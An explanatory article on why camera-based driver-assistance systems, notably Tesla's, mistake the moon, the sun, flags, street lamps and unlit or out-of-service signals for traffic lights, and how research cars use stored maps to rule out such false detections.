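# False traffic lights: driver-assistance cars that mistook the moon, roadside signs and lights carried on trucks for signals

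## How a car recognises a traffic light, and how it can report one that is not there

In July 2021 a Tesla driver posted a video of his car's screen repeatedly showing a low yellow moon as a yellow traffic light. The AI Incident Database's *Tesla's Autopilot Misidentified the Moon as Yellow Stop Light* reproduces his complaint that the car kept trying to slow down for the moon.

Cars that respond to traffic lights recognise them mostly with cameras. Signals are small and much of their meaning lies in colour, so laser scanners (LiDAR) and radar usually add only supporting evidence, according to *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving*, a survey of the field by Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026). A system makes a false detection, or false positive, when it reports a traffic light that is absent or that does not control the car's road. It makes a missed detection, or false negative,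 when it fails to report a real and relevant light. The survey still lists suppressing false positives among the open problems.

### From the image to the brakes

The car's software first searches the image for candidate regions, patches that might hold a signal. Some detectors find these patches and then examine each one, while the popular YOLO family does both in a single pass, according to the review *YOLOv1 to YOLOv10* (2024). Both kinds have to accept doubtful patches, because a distant signal covers very few pixels. Older programs that looked for the right colour or shape also picked up brake lights, reflections and pedestrian signals, according to *aUToLights* (Wu, Amenta and colleagues, 2023), which describes the system on the University of Toronto's self-driving car. A yellow moon easily passes this step, which does no harm if a later step rejects it.

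Next, a classifier determines whether a patch shows a signal head, the housing with its lamps. The moon can pass this test, though it should not, because modern classifiers are neural networks that score a patch against the classes in their training data, and an object that belongs to none of them can still score well on the nearest. In *TLD-READY*, Polley, Pavlitska and colleagues (2024) describe a minor version of this problem from test drives in Karlsruhe, where their network labelled signals with unfamiliar combined arrows as plain round lights or straight arrows. At night, the housing of a real signal can also be nearly invisible, leaving the camera with little more than a yellow disc on a dark sky.

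The system also classifies the light's state as red, yellow, green, flashing or off. It can assign the wrong colour to a real light, and when it mistakes another object for a signal, it gives that object a state too. Owners have reported cars that mistook the sun for a red light, according to Business Insider's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving tech keeps getting fooled by the moon* (2021). Yellow is harder to recognise because most image collections contain few examples of it. In *Traffic Light Recognition Using Deep Learning and Prior Maps for Autonomous Cars*, Possatti, Guidolini and colleagues (2019) merged red and yellow into one class for their research car in Vitória, Brazil, reasoning that the car should stop before a yellow light rather than drive on.

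Distance is harder. Wu and colleagues explain that depth estimates from a single camera are poor in the sky region, that stereo cameras are unreliable at long range, and that a laser scanner's limited vertical view can miss a high signal altogether. For a light that is missing from its map, their system therefore assumes that the object has the standard size of a traffic light and works back from its size in the image. In a simple camera model the calculation is

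distance = focal length in pixels × assumed real height ÷ height in the image in pixels.

The moon spans about half a degree of sky, the same as a 30-centimetre traffic-light lamp about 33 metres away. A distance calculation that assumes the moon is such a lamp will therefore place it about 33 metres from the car.

Tracking links detections of the same object in successive frames and follows its position, and it is commonly used to reduce false detections. The Toronto system ignores a light until it has appeared in two consecutive frames, on the assumption that false detections are unlikely to recur in the same place. That is sensible for glints and camera noise, but the moon stays in view all evening, and so does a signal on the back of the truck in front. A further filter compares the sequence of colours with the order in which real signals change, but the system has already classified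 the object as a traffic light by then, and the filter only determines which state it is in.

The same software treats traffic lights as stationary. If a program mistakes the moon for a traffic light 33 metres ahead, a car at motorway speed passes that point in little more than a second. The moon is still in view, so the next detections create a new light further on. Toronto's software is not Tesla's, so this is only a possible mechanism, but it fits what Udayavani's *Tesla’s Autopilot feature mistakes moon for yellow traffic light* (2021) describes on the Tesla's screen, where a light came closer, passed, and was replaced by another.

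Many junctions show a driver several signals at once, so the system has to judge whether each detected light is relevant, meaning that it governs the car's lane. *Robust Traffic Light Detection Using Salience-Sensitive Loss* (2023) defines a light as relevant if it would directly influence the car's next decision on an otherwise empty road. For a car in a left-turn lane, only the left-turn signal is relevant. Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *One Perception, All Maneuvers* that colour is not enough to determine relevance. Possatti and colleagues wrote in 2019 that no method could robustly pick out the relevant lights from images alone, and they used a map prior, a stored record of where the lights stand. Polley and colleagues used the arrows painted on the road instead. Their method reached 96 per cent accuracy on a German dataset but gave inadequate results on the streets of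 Karlsruhe.

The last step is deciding whether to slow. The Brazilian car slows, and stops if necessary, for red and yellow lights. It does the same when its map records a light whose state the camera cannot determine. Zou and colleagues similarly treat a wrong "go" as more dangerous than a wrong "stop". That seems right at a junction, but on a fast road with no junction, a wrong "stop" is the error to worry about, because the drivers behind have no reason to expect it.

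Some systems combine these steps. The network that Zou and colleagues built takes one image and gives a colour and a "go" or "stop" for each of four manoeuvres (straight on, left, right and U-turn). An end-to-end network goes further and produces driving commands directly from camera images. It may have no separate tracking or relevance step for an engineer to inspect, but it can still fail in all the ways above.

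### Three kinds of false signal

In some false detections, the classifier mislabels another object, such as the moon, the sun or a roadside sign, as a traffic light. Better training could in principle prevent these errors.

A car can also detect a real signal head that is not controlling traffic, because it is cargo on a truck or is installed but unlit and out of service. A classifier that detects signal heads on a truck has identified the objects correctly. The system can recognise them as cargo only by noticing that they move with the traffic and that a vehicle is carrying them. More training on what signals look like will not help it do this, and might even make it more confident in the mistake.

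The system can also respond to a working signal meant for another lane or road. It may identify the object, its position and its colour correctly and be wrong only about whether the signal applies to the car.

Published tests do not score these kinds the same way. Polley and colleagues, for example, counted signals facing other directions as correct answers in their test images, so a detector gets credit for finding one even though a car that braked for it would be responding to a false signal.

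### Counting the errors

Suppose a car passes ten lights that it must obey. The system reports twelve lights, of which eight are real and relevant. That makes four false detections and two missed detections. Precision is the share of the system's reports that are correct, here 8 out of 12, or 67 per cent. Recall is the share of the ten lights that it reports, here 8 out of 10, or 80 per cent. Detectors give each report a confidence score and discard reports that score below a threshold. A higher threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall, because it removes faint but genuine lights along with false ones.

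The detector that Polley and colleagues later drove around Karlsruhe had a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.54 on 12,453 test images. The scoring was strict because it covered twenty classes, most of them combinations of colour and arrow, and counted a real light with the wrong arrow as an error. On the test drives, the detector made a significant number of false detections, particularly where no traffic light was in view. The test-image figures do not capture this problem. Where there are no lights, recall has no meaning and every report is false, so the rate of false reports matters more to a driver. The car's camera delivered 40 images a second, or 144,000 an hour, so a false detection in one image out of every 10,000 would mean about 14 an hour before tracking removed any.

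On their own benchmark, Zou and colleagues found that their network gave "stop" for 4.2 per cent of the manoeuvres that the signals allowed and "go" for 13.7 per cent of those that the signals forbade. ResNet-18, a standard image network, made slightly fewer wrong stops (3.4 per cent) but far more wrong goes (32.2 per cent). These rates are a poor guide to how a network would handle the moon over a motorway, because the researchers kept only images from near signalised junctions and removed ordinary stretches of road.

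### The screen and the brakes

Tesla's cars show drivers a visualization, a picture of the surroundings, on the car's screen. The Karlsruhe research car also displayed its detections so that the people inside could monitor them. A program can draw a traffic light as soon as it has a detection. Before slowing the car, it should also judge that the light is relevant, that its state calls for a stop and that the car is close enough to act, and the feature that responds to lights must be on. Engineers can set different standards of evidence for drawing a light and for slowing the car.

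The moon video shows why it matters to distinguish a false detection from phantom braking, which is braking by a driver-assistance system with no real hazard or signal to justify it. In *Tesla Autopilot Mistakes Moon for Yellow Traffic Light*, Robitzki described a car that held a steady 64 miles per hour while the false lights went by on the screen. The driver, whose reply appears in SlashGear's *Tesla Autopilot System Thinks The Moon Is A Yellow Light*, said that he noticed a slight hesitation when a light appeared. A picture of the screen is good evidence of a false detection but weak evidence of phantom braking. Better evidence of braking would be a record of the car's speed or, failing that, the driver's account.

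Because these are driver-assistance systems, the driver also has to correct their mistakes. Jalopnik's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving Feature Mistakes Moon For Yellow Traffic Light* places Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's paid package, at Level 2, where the car can steer and control its speed but the driver must constantly watch the road and be ready to take over immediately. Business Insider noted that Tesla's traffic-light feature was still in beta in 2021 and that owners had to switch it on themselves. If the system misses a red light, the driver has to brake. If it slows for a false one, the driver has to notice that there is no reason to slow and press the accelerator before the car behind gets too close. UCF's *Tesla’s Full Self-Driving Tech Keeps Getting Fooled by the Moon*, a short comment from the University of Central Florida, concluded that designers need to keep the driver attentive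 and involved.

### What counts as context

A person who glances at the moon does not need a close look at its surface to know that it is no traffic light. It hangs in the sky with no pole or wire, and it never gets any nearer. Evidence of this sort, which comes from somewhere other than the object's own appearance, is context. Jamali, Davidsson and colleagues (2025), in *Context in object detection*, a review of more than 265 publications, go back to a list that the psychologist Irving Biederman and his colleagues drew up in 1982. It has five relations between an object and its surroundings:

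- probability: objects tend to occur in some scenes and not in others
- position: within a scene, an object tends to occur in certain places
- interposition: an object interrupts the background behind it
- support: objects tend to rest on something
- familiar size: an object has a limited range of sizes relative to other things

The moon does not meet several of these conditions for a traffic light. It has no support, and clouds and trees pass in front of it, whereas a signal 33 metres away would hide them. A signal head on a truck has support, but the wrong kind. Jamali and colleagues add to Biederman's list time, meaning information from earlier and later frames, and knowledge that a system has before it processes the scene, such as its location.

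Context-free detection is deciding that something is a traffic light from its appearance alone. A classifier that receives one small patch of an image at a time comes close to this. YOLO, the one-stage detector introduced in *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015), processes the whole image at once, so it can learn what usually surrounds an object. The paper compared it with Fast R-CNN, a leading detector that classified separate regions, on photographs of twenty everyday kinds of object. Of Fast R-CNN's top detections, 13.6 per cent were background containing no object, almost three times YOLO's rate. YOLO placed its boxes less accurately and had more trouble with small objects, which is a drawback for detecting traffic lights.

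So hardly any current detector is strictly context-free, and the term describes a matter of degree. But a network that receives the whole image may still use it badly, because it learns whatever associations helped in training. *Measuring the Impact of Scene Level Objects on Object Detection* (2024) notes that when an object is partly hidden or the image is poor, a model can learn to recognise the object's presence from the background. A small yellow light above the road and straight ahead at dusk is where a traffic light would normally be, and a network trained mostly on junctions may have seen few such scenes without one. The context could then make the network more likely to mistake the moon for a traffic light. A single image also cannot show how the object moves from frame to frame, or provide a record of whether any signal stands at that spot.

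## Research cars from 2011 and the use of maps to rule out false lights

In 2011, engineers at Google and Stanford University gave their research cars maps showing where traffic lights were. The DARPA Urban Challenge, a 2007 race for driverless cars run by the US military's research agency, had used a closed course without traffic lights, so the cars that finished it had never needed to read one. *Traffic Light Mapping and Detection* (Fairfield and Urmson, 2011) proposed a stored map from which the car can predict where each signal will appear. *Towards Fully Autonomous Driving* (Levinson, Askeland and colleagues, 2011) describes a similar method on Junior, the Volkswagen Passat that Stanford had entered in the race. According to Possatti and colleagues, Lindner and colleagues had already used a cruder version, with a map and GPS to switch on their recognition software only near junctions.

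*Vision for Looking at Traffic Lights* (Jensen, Philipsen and colleagues, 2016), a survey that mostly covers work from 2009 to 2015, lists billboards as a source of false positives, along with the brake lights, reflections and pedestrian signals that caused errors in older programs. It does not list the sun or the moon. In *Exploiting 3D Semantic Scene Priors for Online Traffic Light Interpretation*, Barnes, Maddern and Posner (2015) explain that such errors are hard to avoid without a map because the detector has to search every part of the image at every size, which gives it as many chances as possible to be wrong.

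### From a survey drive to a patch of the image

To make the map, someone first drives the route with a camera running. One image gives the direction to a traffic light but not its distance. If the car's position is known, images from two places give two lines of sight, and triangulation locates the light where they cross. In practice the lines never quite meet, so Google's method, as Possatti and colleagues describe it, used least squares to find the point that best fits all the sightings. Stanford's method tracked a light through successive frames and then triangulated its position.

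A map made this way cannot include the moon, except through a gross measurement error. The moon is so far away that its direction barely changes as the car drives, so the lines of sight to it are parallel and never cross.

Google's map also recorded which traffic each light governed, which Fairfield and Urmson call the light's control semantics. According to Jensen and colleagues, the system guessed this from the width of the junction and the direction the lights faced, and the map listed the states each light could show. If a light has no arrow lamp, the software can reject an arrow that the camera seems to find there.

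On later drives, the software works out where each mapped light should appear in the current image. It combines the light's surveyed position with the car's position and heading to find how far the light is ahead of the camera, to its side and above it. A simple camera model then gives

pixels to the side of the image centre = focal length in pixels × distance to the side ÷ distance ahead

pixels above the image centre = focal length in pixels × height above the camera ÷ distance ahead.

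If the focal length is 1,000 pixels and the light is 50 metres ahead of the camera, 2 metres to the right and 4 metres above it, the light should appear 40 pixels right of the image centre and 80 pixels above it. The software draws a box around that point, called a region of interest, and looks for the light only there.

According to Levinson and colleagues, Junior's software began looking for a light at a distance set by the camera's resolution and the car's braking distance. It compared the region inside the box with a template of a traffic light and multiplied the result into a histogram filter, a grid of probabilities that carries over from frame to frame. It then blurred the grid slightly to allow for error, took the most probable cell as the light's position and read the colour there. Where a junction had several lights for the same lane, the software treated each as a separate measurement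 of the same state, so that one hidden or superfluous light would matter less. It ignored the left-turn lights when the car was in another lane.

In a separate Stanford overview paper, Levinson, Askeland and colleagues (2011) report tests in a range of lighting conditions and say that the method let the car cross signalled junctions in real traffic for the first time. They also say that Junior had driven itself for hundreds of miles, always with a safety driver who sometimes had to take over. They give no error figures for traffic lights, so the paper shows that the method could work but not how often it produced a false light.

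### The size check

A map also provides a test of size, because the distance to the light is known before anyone looks at the image:

expected height in pixels = focal length in pixels × real height ÷ distance.

When a light is missing from its map, the Toronto system assumes the light's real size and calculates the distance from its size in the image. This calculation gives a distance whatever the object's real size, so it can't show that the object is the wrong size for a traffic light. When the distance comes from the map, the size in the image is independent evidence of whether the object is a traffic light.

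In a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 30-centimetre lamp should appear 3 pixels tall at 100 metres, 9 pixels at 33 metres and 30 pixels at 10 metres. The moon stays about 9 pixels tall as the car moves. Even if it were directly behind a mapped signal, it would be the right size only when the car was about 33 metres from the signal.

Barnes and colleagues built this check into their detector. They used the British standards for signal dimensions and the uncertainty in the distance to calculate the smallest and largest sizes a light could have in the image. The software searched only between those limits, at no more than 20 sizes.

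### How a prior changes what a detection is worth

A map helps most where it records no lights at all, and Bayes' rule shows by how much. The rule combines two things: how strongly the image suggests a traffic light, and how likely a light was to be there before the camera looked, which is the prior. For a detector that either reports a light or does not,

chance that a report is true = (hit rate × prior) ÷ (hit rate × prior + false-alarm rate × (1 − prior)).

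In an invented example, a detector reports 99 per cent of real lights and 0.1 per cent of lookalikes. Close to a mapped junction, half of the promising patches in the image might be real lights, so a report there is 99.9 per cent likely to be true. On a stretch of motorway with no mapped lights, perhaps one promising patch in 10,000 is a real light. Out of a million such patches, the detector reports 99 of the 100 real lights and about 1,000 of the 999,900 lookalikes. A report there is only about 9 per cent likely to be true, although the detector and the image are just as good.

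Waiting for a second frame does little to fix this, because the moon stays in view and a second report of it adds almost no evidence. Two reports in a row would raise the 9 per cent to about 99 per cent only if errors in successive frames were independent.

Waiting for repeated detections can also make a system miss real lights. Jensen and colleagues cite a system that accepted a light only after three consecutive detections, which improved precision by 12.16 per cent but reduced recall by 6.27 per cent. Another system checked for consistency over time and cut its false detections by only a third.

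Two ways of using a map differ in the prior they supply to Bayes' rule. A strict region of interest amounts to a prior of zero everywhere outside the box, so the software cannot report a light there, however clear the image. Barnes and colleagues used a softer prior inside their search region. They multiplied the classifier's score for each location by the probability of a light at that point, so a candidate close to the mapped position counted for more than an equally good one near the edge. The region was large enough to contain the light with 99.99 per cent confidence, provided that the map was right and the researchers had estimated its errors correctly.

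### Tests of map priors

The Oxford experiment is the most direct test of what the prior contributes, because Barnes and colleagues ran their detector with and without it. They recorded over 30 kilometres of driving on public roads in and around Oxford, past 102 traffic lights that they had marked by hand in a 3D map. They used one recording for training. The others covered the same route at a similar time of day, the same route in the afternoon, and a different route. The researchers then added errors to the car's position to imitate equipment ranging from a professional system costing upwards of £100,000 to a £35 consumer GPS receiver.

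They measured precision at a setting where the detector found 99 per cent of the lights. The prior improved precision by up to 40 per cent over a search of the whole image with no map information. Weighting the scores by location, rather than only restricting the search, accounted for up to 15 per cent. More accurate positioning generally helped, but with diminishing returns. A system with a position uncertainty of 0.6 metres did about as well as the most accurate one. Knowing only how many lights to expect in the image, without their positions, also improved the results considerably.

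That last result matters for ordinary cars, which cannot carry £100,000 of positioning equipment. Motorways usually have no traffic lights, and a coarse map and a cheap receiver should be enough to establish that a car should expect none. The experiment did not test this case directly, and it included no driving at night, when the moon is most likely to cause trouble. According to the paper, the principle applies equally in the dark.

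Possatti and colleagues combined a map with a modern neural-network detector, YOLOv3, on their research car in Vitória. To make the map, someone drove the route with a laser scanner while software collected the laser points that fell inside the detector's boxes and grouped them into clusters. The centre of each cluster became a candidate light. A person then deleted the false candidates and those that did not apply to the route. This manual step was necessary because the laser often hit something behind a small signal or missed the signal altogether.

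The software runs the detector on the camera image only when the car is within 100 metres of a mapped light. It places an imaginary sphere with a radius of 1.5 metres around the mapped position, projects it into the image, and discards every detection whose centre falls outside. If several remain, the software takes the light's state from the one closest to a mapped position. Given the camera's published resolution and field of view, the sphere covers a circle about 30 pixels across at 100 metres, which is less than 0.1 per cent of the image. At 20 metres it covers about 1.4 per cent. The software therefore discards almost all false detections elsewhere in the image.

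The team tested the system on recordings from five routes and reported that it could correctly identify the relevant light. The conditions were favourable, since the researchers had made and corrected a map for each route and left rain and darkness out of the study. Their result shows that a good map can help a car pick out the relevant light on a known route, but not that the system would recognise lights reliably across a city.

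### Toronto's change of method

The University of Toronto's student team changed its mind about how much to trust the map. In *Zeus* (2020), Burnett, Qian and colleagues describe the car of that name, with which the team won the second year of a North American student competition in June 2019. The event was held at MCity, a mock town for testing self-driving cars at the University of Michigan. One challenge required the car to respond to lights at a series of 13 junctions. The teams could not visit the course beforehand, had an hour for minor adjustments and got two attempts. Zeus carried a camera with a narrow field of view that extended its range for detecting objects from 50 to 100 metres.

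Wu and colleagues, who built the team's later system, aUToLights, say that the earlier work started from the map. They reversed the order because roadworks and maintenance introduce errors into maps. Their software first searches the whole image with a neural network, then matches its detections to the mapped lights. It calculates the distance in the image between each detection and each mapped light's predicted position, and rules out pairs that are too far apart or of different types, such as a detected three-lamp head and a mapped five-lamp one. From the remaining pairs, it chooses the combination with the smallest total distance.

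The software reports a mapped light only if a detection matches it. When a detection matches no light on the map, the software keeps it as a possible new signal, accepts it after the usual two frames and stores its position.

This helps the car cope with an outdated map but makes it worse at rejecting the moon. A system that searches only around mapped lights cannot report a light over an empty motorway. The newer system can do so after a fraction of a second, and it would then keep a record of a traffic light that never existed. Wu and colleagues accept this risk because they assume that false detections are scattered at random.

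Their test could not show how well that assumption holds on ordinary roads, because the roughly 10,000 test images came from MCity and a closed track in Toronto where the team had set up its own signals. Matching detections to the map reduced the average error in a light's position from 1.19 to 0.39 metres but left classification accuracy unchanged at 92.8 per cent. Adding tracking and the rules about colour sequences raised accuracy to 96.0 per cent. The full system missed 659 lights, partly because of the two-frame wait and partly because the experiment lost some data. None of these figures gives the number of false lights per hour on a road without signals.

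Wu and colleagues' training data included a class for unlit signals only for heads with four lamps, because the flashing yellow arrow used in Michigan goes dark between flashes. An unlit three-lamp signal had no correct class, so the network could only ignore it or label it with a state it was not showing. Possatti and colleagues removed unlit signals from one of their two training collections, and their detector had no class for them. This may do little harm on a mapped route, but it matters more when a car meets unlit signals that are not yet in service or are being carried on a truck.

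### When the map is wrong

A map prior makes a car discount a real traffic light that is missing from the map, just as it discounts the moon. In the invented example, a detection on an unmapped stretch was 9 per cent likely to be true, and a temporary signal at roadworks would start with the same low figure. Jensen and colleagues warned in 2016 that heavy reliance on maps could lead to critical missed detections in this situation. Missing a real light is more dangerous than detecting a false one, because the car may drive through a red signal into a single lane of oncoming traffic.

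The opposite error occurs when workers remove a light that is still on the map. The Brazilian car, which slows for a mapped light whose state it cannot determine, would brake at a junction where the signal had gone. Stanford's published summary has no step for reporting that a light is absent, though the full software may have handled this case differently. As described, the software takes the most probable cell in the region and reads its colour, whatever is there. A map intended to prevent false lights can therefore also create them, and they would recur at the same spot until someone corrected the map. Toronto's newer system avoids this error by not reporting a light that the camera cannot find, at the risk of ignoring a real signal that is hidden or too faint.

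An error in the car's estimated position moves the search region away from the light. With the 1,000-pixel camera used above, a sideways error of 30 centimetres shifts the light's expected position by 6 pixels when the light is 50 metres away and by 30 pixels at 10 metres. A one-degree error in heading shifts it by about 17 pixels at any distance. The usual remedy is a larger search region, which lets in more brake lights and reflections. Barnes and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, the region fills the image and the map's positions no longer help.

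Equipment costs and manual labour also limited these methods. Junior located itself to within 10 centimetres sideways, but its sensors were worth several hundred thousand US dollars. The equipment added to Zeus cost 175,000 Canadian dollars. People marked or checked the lights by hand in both Oxford and Vitória. The Oxford results suggest that spending more on positioning helps little beyond a certain point, so the harder problem may be keeping the map complete and up to date. The absence of a traffic light on a map is good evidence that there is none only if someone has surveyed the road recently.

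The strength of the early evidence is also hard to judge. Jensen and colleagues found that most research groups tested their systems on private collections of images, some with as few as 35 traffic lights. Some groups counted a light as recognised if the software got it right in just one frame of a sequence. They also note that one car drove a 100-kilometre route in real traffic with the help of mapped lights, but that its developers published no figures for how well it recognised them. This was the Mercedes project known as Bertha, which Burnett and colleagues date to 2014.

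### Recognition without a detailed map

Because of these costs, researchers still want cars to recognise lights, and decide which ones apply, from images alone, as human drivers do on roads they have never seen. Polley and colleagues tried this in 2024 using painted arrows, and Zou and colleagues tried it in 2026 using a single network. With that network, nobody has to record which light governs which lane, but it still gives a wrong "go" far too often for a car without an attentive driver.

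Its much lower rate of wrong stops is harder to interpret, because the test images all came from near junctions with traffic lights, where most things that look like a traffic light are one. A network can do well there and still be unreliable on a motorway, where nearly every apparent light is something else. Researchers would need many hours of ordinary driving on roads without signals to measure how reliable it is there.

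As of 2026, mapless methods have made progress on deciding which of several real lights applies to the car, but they have not yet been shown to replace the map's other function, which is to help rule out lights where there should be none. A network might learn to do this from the appearance of the road, since a motorway looks different from a junction, but that depends on how much road without traffic lights its training includes. The research cars got the same information from a list of traffic light positions, which their engineers could check.

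## 2020: Tesla's camera-based control misreads flags, signs and unlit signals

In April 2020 Tesla released Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control to ordinary owners in the United States. The feature responds to traffic lights without a complete map of their locations. It builds on two older functions: Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the car in front, and Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. While either is on, the feature slows the car for traffic lights, stop signs and some road markings.

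Owners in Tesla's early-access programme had a version of the feature in March, and Electrek's *Tesla self-driving traffic light and stop-sign interaction explained in leaked manual* (2020) reproduced its instructions. Teslascope (2020), which logs Tesla's software updates, recorded another test version on three cars on 16 April. The wide US release, version 2020.12.6, began on 24 April, according to Teslarati's *Tesla owners with the new Traffic Light update are revealing some interesting experiences*.

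This design uses GPS and map data to support the cameras. Owners must download the latest maps before they can turn the feature on. But Tesla's *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, a page of the current Model S manual, explains that the feature relies heavily on the cameras because even the newest map data omits some lights and signs. The car therefore can't ignore every light that is missing from the map. The map could still raise or lower the car's confidence in a detection, but the manual does not explain whether it does.

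### From a detected light to a stop

According to the April release notes, which Electrek also printed, the car would slow for "all detected traffic lights, including green, blinking yellow, and off lights". As the car approached a light, it displayed a message on the screen and began to slow, and a red line on the visualization marked where it would stop. To continue, even at a green light, the driver had to press the accelerator briefly or push down the gear selector. The line then turned grey and the car returned to its set speed. Without this confirmation, the car stopped at the line.

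Stopping for green lights is a sensible precaution, because the car still slows and waits for the driver if the software mistakes a red light for a green one. But it also means that a false detection of any colour can make the car stop. A Tesla with the April software would slow for a false green light that a car programmed to slow only for red and yellow would drive past.

False green lights do seem to occur. In *Purple Streetlights Are Seen As Green Traffic Lights*, an owner who posts as RNHurt described failing LED street lamps that appeared on the car's screen as green signals. These lamps make white light by passing blue light through a phosphor coating, and they turn purple when the coating fails. Many junctions in the owner's area have a street lamp at each corner, so the false signals appeared where real ones would be, and a map of junctions would not have exposed them. The evidence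 of false detection is weak because it comes from a single forum post about what the screen showed, and the post gives no evidence that the car braked.

Tesla soon relaxed the confirmation rule. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Traffic Light & Stop Sign Control Manual Updated* (2020) describes a manual page from June that allowed a car in the US to follow another car through a green light without confirmation if the driver's hands were on the wheel. Canadian drivers still had to confirm. The current manual has the same exception for green and unlit signals, so an object mistaken for either is now most likely to slow a car with no other car ahead of it.

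A false red or yellow light is harder for the driver to dismiss. According to the manual, Tesla did not design the car to go through a red light, or one that turns yellow when there is room to stop safely. The car may also stop if the light changes from green to yellow after the driver has confirmed to continue. A false light that flickers between colours could therefore cancel that confirmation.

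The condition about room to stop may explain why some false lights slow a car and others do not. The sun looks about as large as the moon, so software that judges distance from a lamp's standard size would place either of them about 33 metres away. The braking needed to stop in a given distance is

deceleration = speed² ÷ (2 × distance).

Stopping within 33 metres from 65 miles per hour (29 metres per second) takes a deceleration of nearly 13 metres per second squared, which is more than ordinary tyres can deliver. Software that checks for room to stop would treat a yellow light at that distance as having changed too late, and drive on. A car has more room to stop for a lookalike fixed beside the road. If it detects the object from 100 metres away at 45 miles per hour, it can stop with ordinary braking, at about 2 metres per second squared. It is only a guess that Tesla's software estimates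 distance this way, but if it does, roadside objects should cause more real stops than objects in the sky.

Tesla also said in the release notes that the feature would slow down often at first and behave more naturally as the company learned from its customers' cars. Electrek concluded that drivers would in effect train the system by using it. But drivers pressed the same pedal for real green lights and false ones, so their confirmations alone would have done little to help the system tell them apart.

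### Lights on the screen that do not slow the car

The visualization shows some traffic lights in bold and others faded. According to the manual, a light appears faded if it is not directly ahead of the camera, for example because it is off to one side or in an adjacent lane, and the car does not slow for it. Tesla used the same wording in an earlier Model Y manual. The later manual also warns drivers that the car will not slow or stop at a junction unless the screen shows a red stop line.

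This warning is about real lights the car might miss, but it also helps in judging pictures of false ones. The software may draw even a bold light without setting a place to stop, so a picture that includes the red line is much better evidence of braking than one that shows only the light.

In the forum thread *Tesla Autopilot/FSD Quirk*, the owner of a 2020 Model 3 describes driving on a highway one morning when the sun was low and slightly orange from haze. The screen showed one false yellow traffic light after another, but the car drove normally. It did not have the Full Self-Driving package and was using only cruise control. The owner guessed that a car with the package would also have continued, but could not test this on a car without it.

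Fading lights that are off to one side is a simple test of relevance. It can stop a car from braking for the next lane's signal, but not for a low sun at the end of a straight road, because the sun is directly ahead.

US road rules would support a stricter test. The Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices is the national standard for road signs and signals, and its chapter *Design Features of Traffic Control Signals* requires at least two main signal faces for traffic going straight on, at least 8 feet apart. At least one must normally be within about 20 degrees of the centre of the approach, measured from a point 10 feet behind the stop line. At 60 miles per hour, drivers should be able to see both from 715 feet away. A single yellow light is therefore suspicious on an American road. A car could check for a second light without a map, but failing to find one is not enough to dismiss the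 first, since a truck can hide the second face or the detector can miss it.

### The stop under a bridge

In the most serious early report, from the first days of the wide release, Teslarati said a Model 3 had stopped under a bridge in the middle of a busy highway. A deactivated traffic light was visible on the right side of the road. The drive was part of a compilation posted by the YouTube channel Dirty Tesla.

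An owner's video, as the trade press described it, is good evidence that the car stopped but weaker evidence of why. Teslarati blamed the unlit signal, which it thought had confused the software behind the visualization. It also noted that Teslas had had trouble with bridges and overpasses before, and that some owners had reported sudden slowing, so the bridge may have contributed.

If the signal was the cause, the car behaved as its release notes described, detecting an unlit light, slowing, and stopping when it received no confirmation. The software correctly recognised a signal head but wrongly treated it as controlling the road.

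Slowing for an unlit signal is often right, because a power failure can turn off the lights at a junction that is still in use. Arizona Department of Transportation (2019) guidance cites a state law that requires drivers to stop completely at a junction whose signal is not working. Tesla's software at least has a response for this case, whereas the Toronto system had no correct label for an unlit three-lamp signal. But the software's exception for following another car creates the opposite problem in Arizona, where a Tesla can follow a driver who wrongly goes through an unlit signal without stopping.

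A signal can also be dark because it has not yet entered service. Drivers should ignore such a signal, but it may look like one that has lost power. US rules therefore require the responsible agency to cover, turn away or take down any signal that is not in operation, for example before it enters service or during a seasonal shutdown.

The Federal Highway Administration's *Interpretation Letter 4(09)-001(I)* (2010) explains the reason for the rule in a reply to John Tatum, a traffic engineer in Marysville, Washington. In *Incoming Interpretation Letter 4(09)-001(I)*, Tatum (2010) had asked about new signals whose lamps were covered but whose reflective borders were still visible, which he believed caused confusion. The agency answered that the borders help drivers notice a junction during a power failure. They have the same effect on an unused signal, so the cover should hide them too. Otherwise,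 drivers who do not know the road might think the power has failed and stop unexpectedly where they have no duty to stop, much as the Model 3 reportedly did ten years later.

The manual's current 11th edition, dated December 2023 (Federal Highway Administration, 2026), still requires covering, turning or removing an unused signal, but only recommends hiding its reflective border. Teslarati did not report whether anyone had covered or turned the signal near the bridge. If it was out of service and in plain view, a human driver new to the road might also have hesitated, but probably would not have stopped on a busy highway while everyone else drove on.

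### Red letters on a flag

In October 2020 a Reddit user called cyntrex posted a video of a Model 3's screen showing traffic lights that changed between red and yellow. The video then showed two flags outside at a petrol station with the word "coop" in bold red and orange letters. Schrader (2020), in *Tesla Autopilot Confuses Red Text on a Flag for Stop Light*, observed that the lights on the screen came on when the wind made the lettering more readable. Interesting Engineering's *Tesla Autopilot Mistakes Red Letters on Flag for Red Traffic Lights* (2020) traced the colours to the round letter "o" and noted that the car was stationary.

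Both articles rely on the same video, but it is strong evidence of a false detection because the lights on the screen changed as the flags moved. The video cannot show phantom braking because the car was already stopped. If the car had been moving, the driver could have faced the flickering light described above, and the next change of colour might have cancelled the driver's confirmation.

A rule that rejected unsupported or impossibly distant objects would have excluded the moon but not these flags. A pole holds each flag at one spot beside the road, and the car gets nearer to it as it drives. A round letter on the flag may even be about the size of a signal lamp.

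The sequence of colours should have been a better clue, because an ordinary three-lamp signal does not go from red to yellow and back to red without turning green. A filter that uses the order of colours only to correct a light's state might still have settled on red or yellow. To reject the flag, the software would have to treat an impossible sequence as evidence that there was no signal.

### Flashing warning lamps

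The owner of a 2018 Model 3 complained on an owners' forum that the car treated almost anything with a flashing warning lamp as a full traffic light. The owner listed lamps at railway and pedestrian crossings, but had trouble most often with "signal ahead" signs with alternating yellow lamps. The car often tried to slow abruptly and jerked back and forth as the lamps alternated. Pressing the accelerator usually stopped this, though the car then often seemed to treat the sign as a green light.

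This is one driver's account, with no record of speed, so it cannot show how common the problem was. It does describe actual braking, which most pictures of false lights do not show, and the same fault at several kinds of device.

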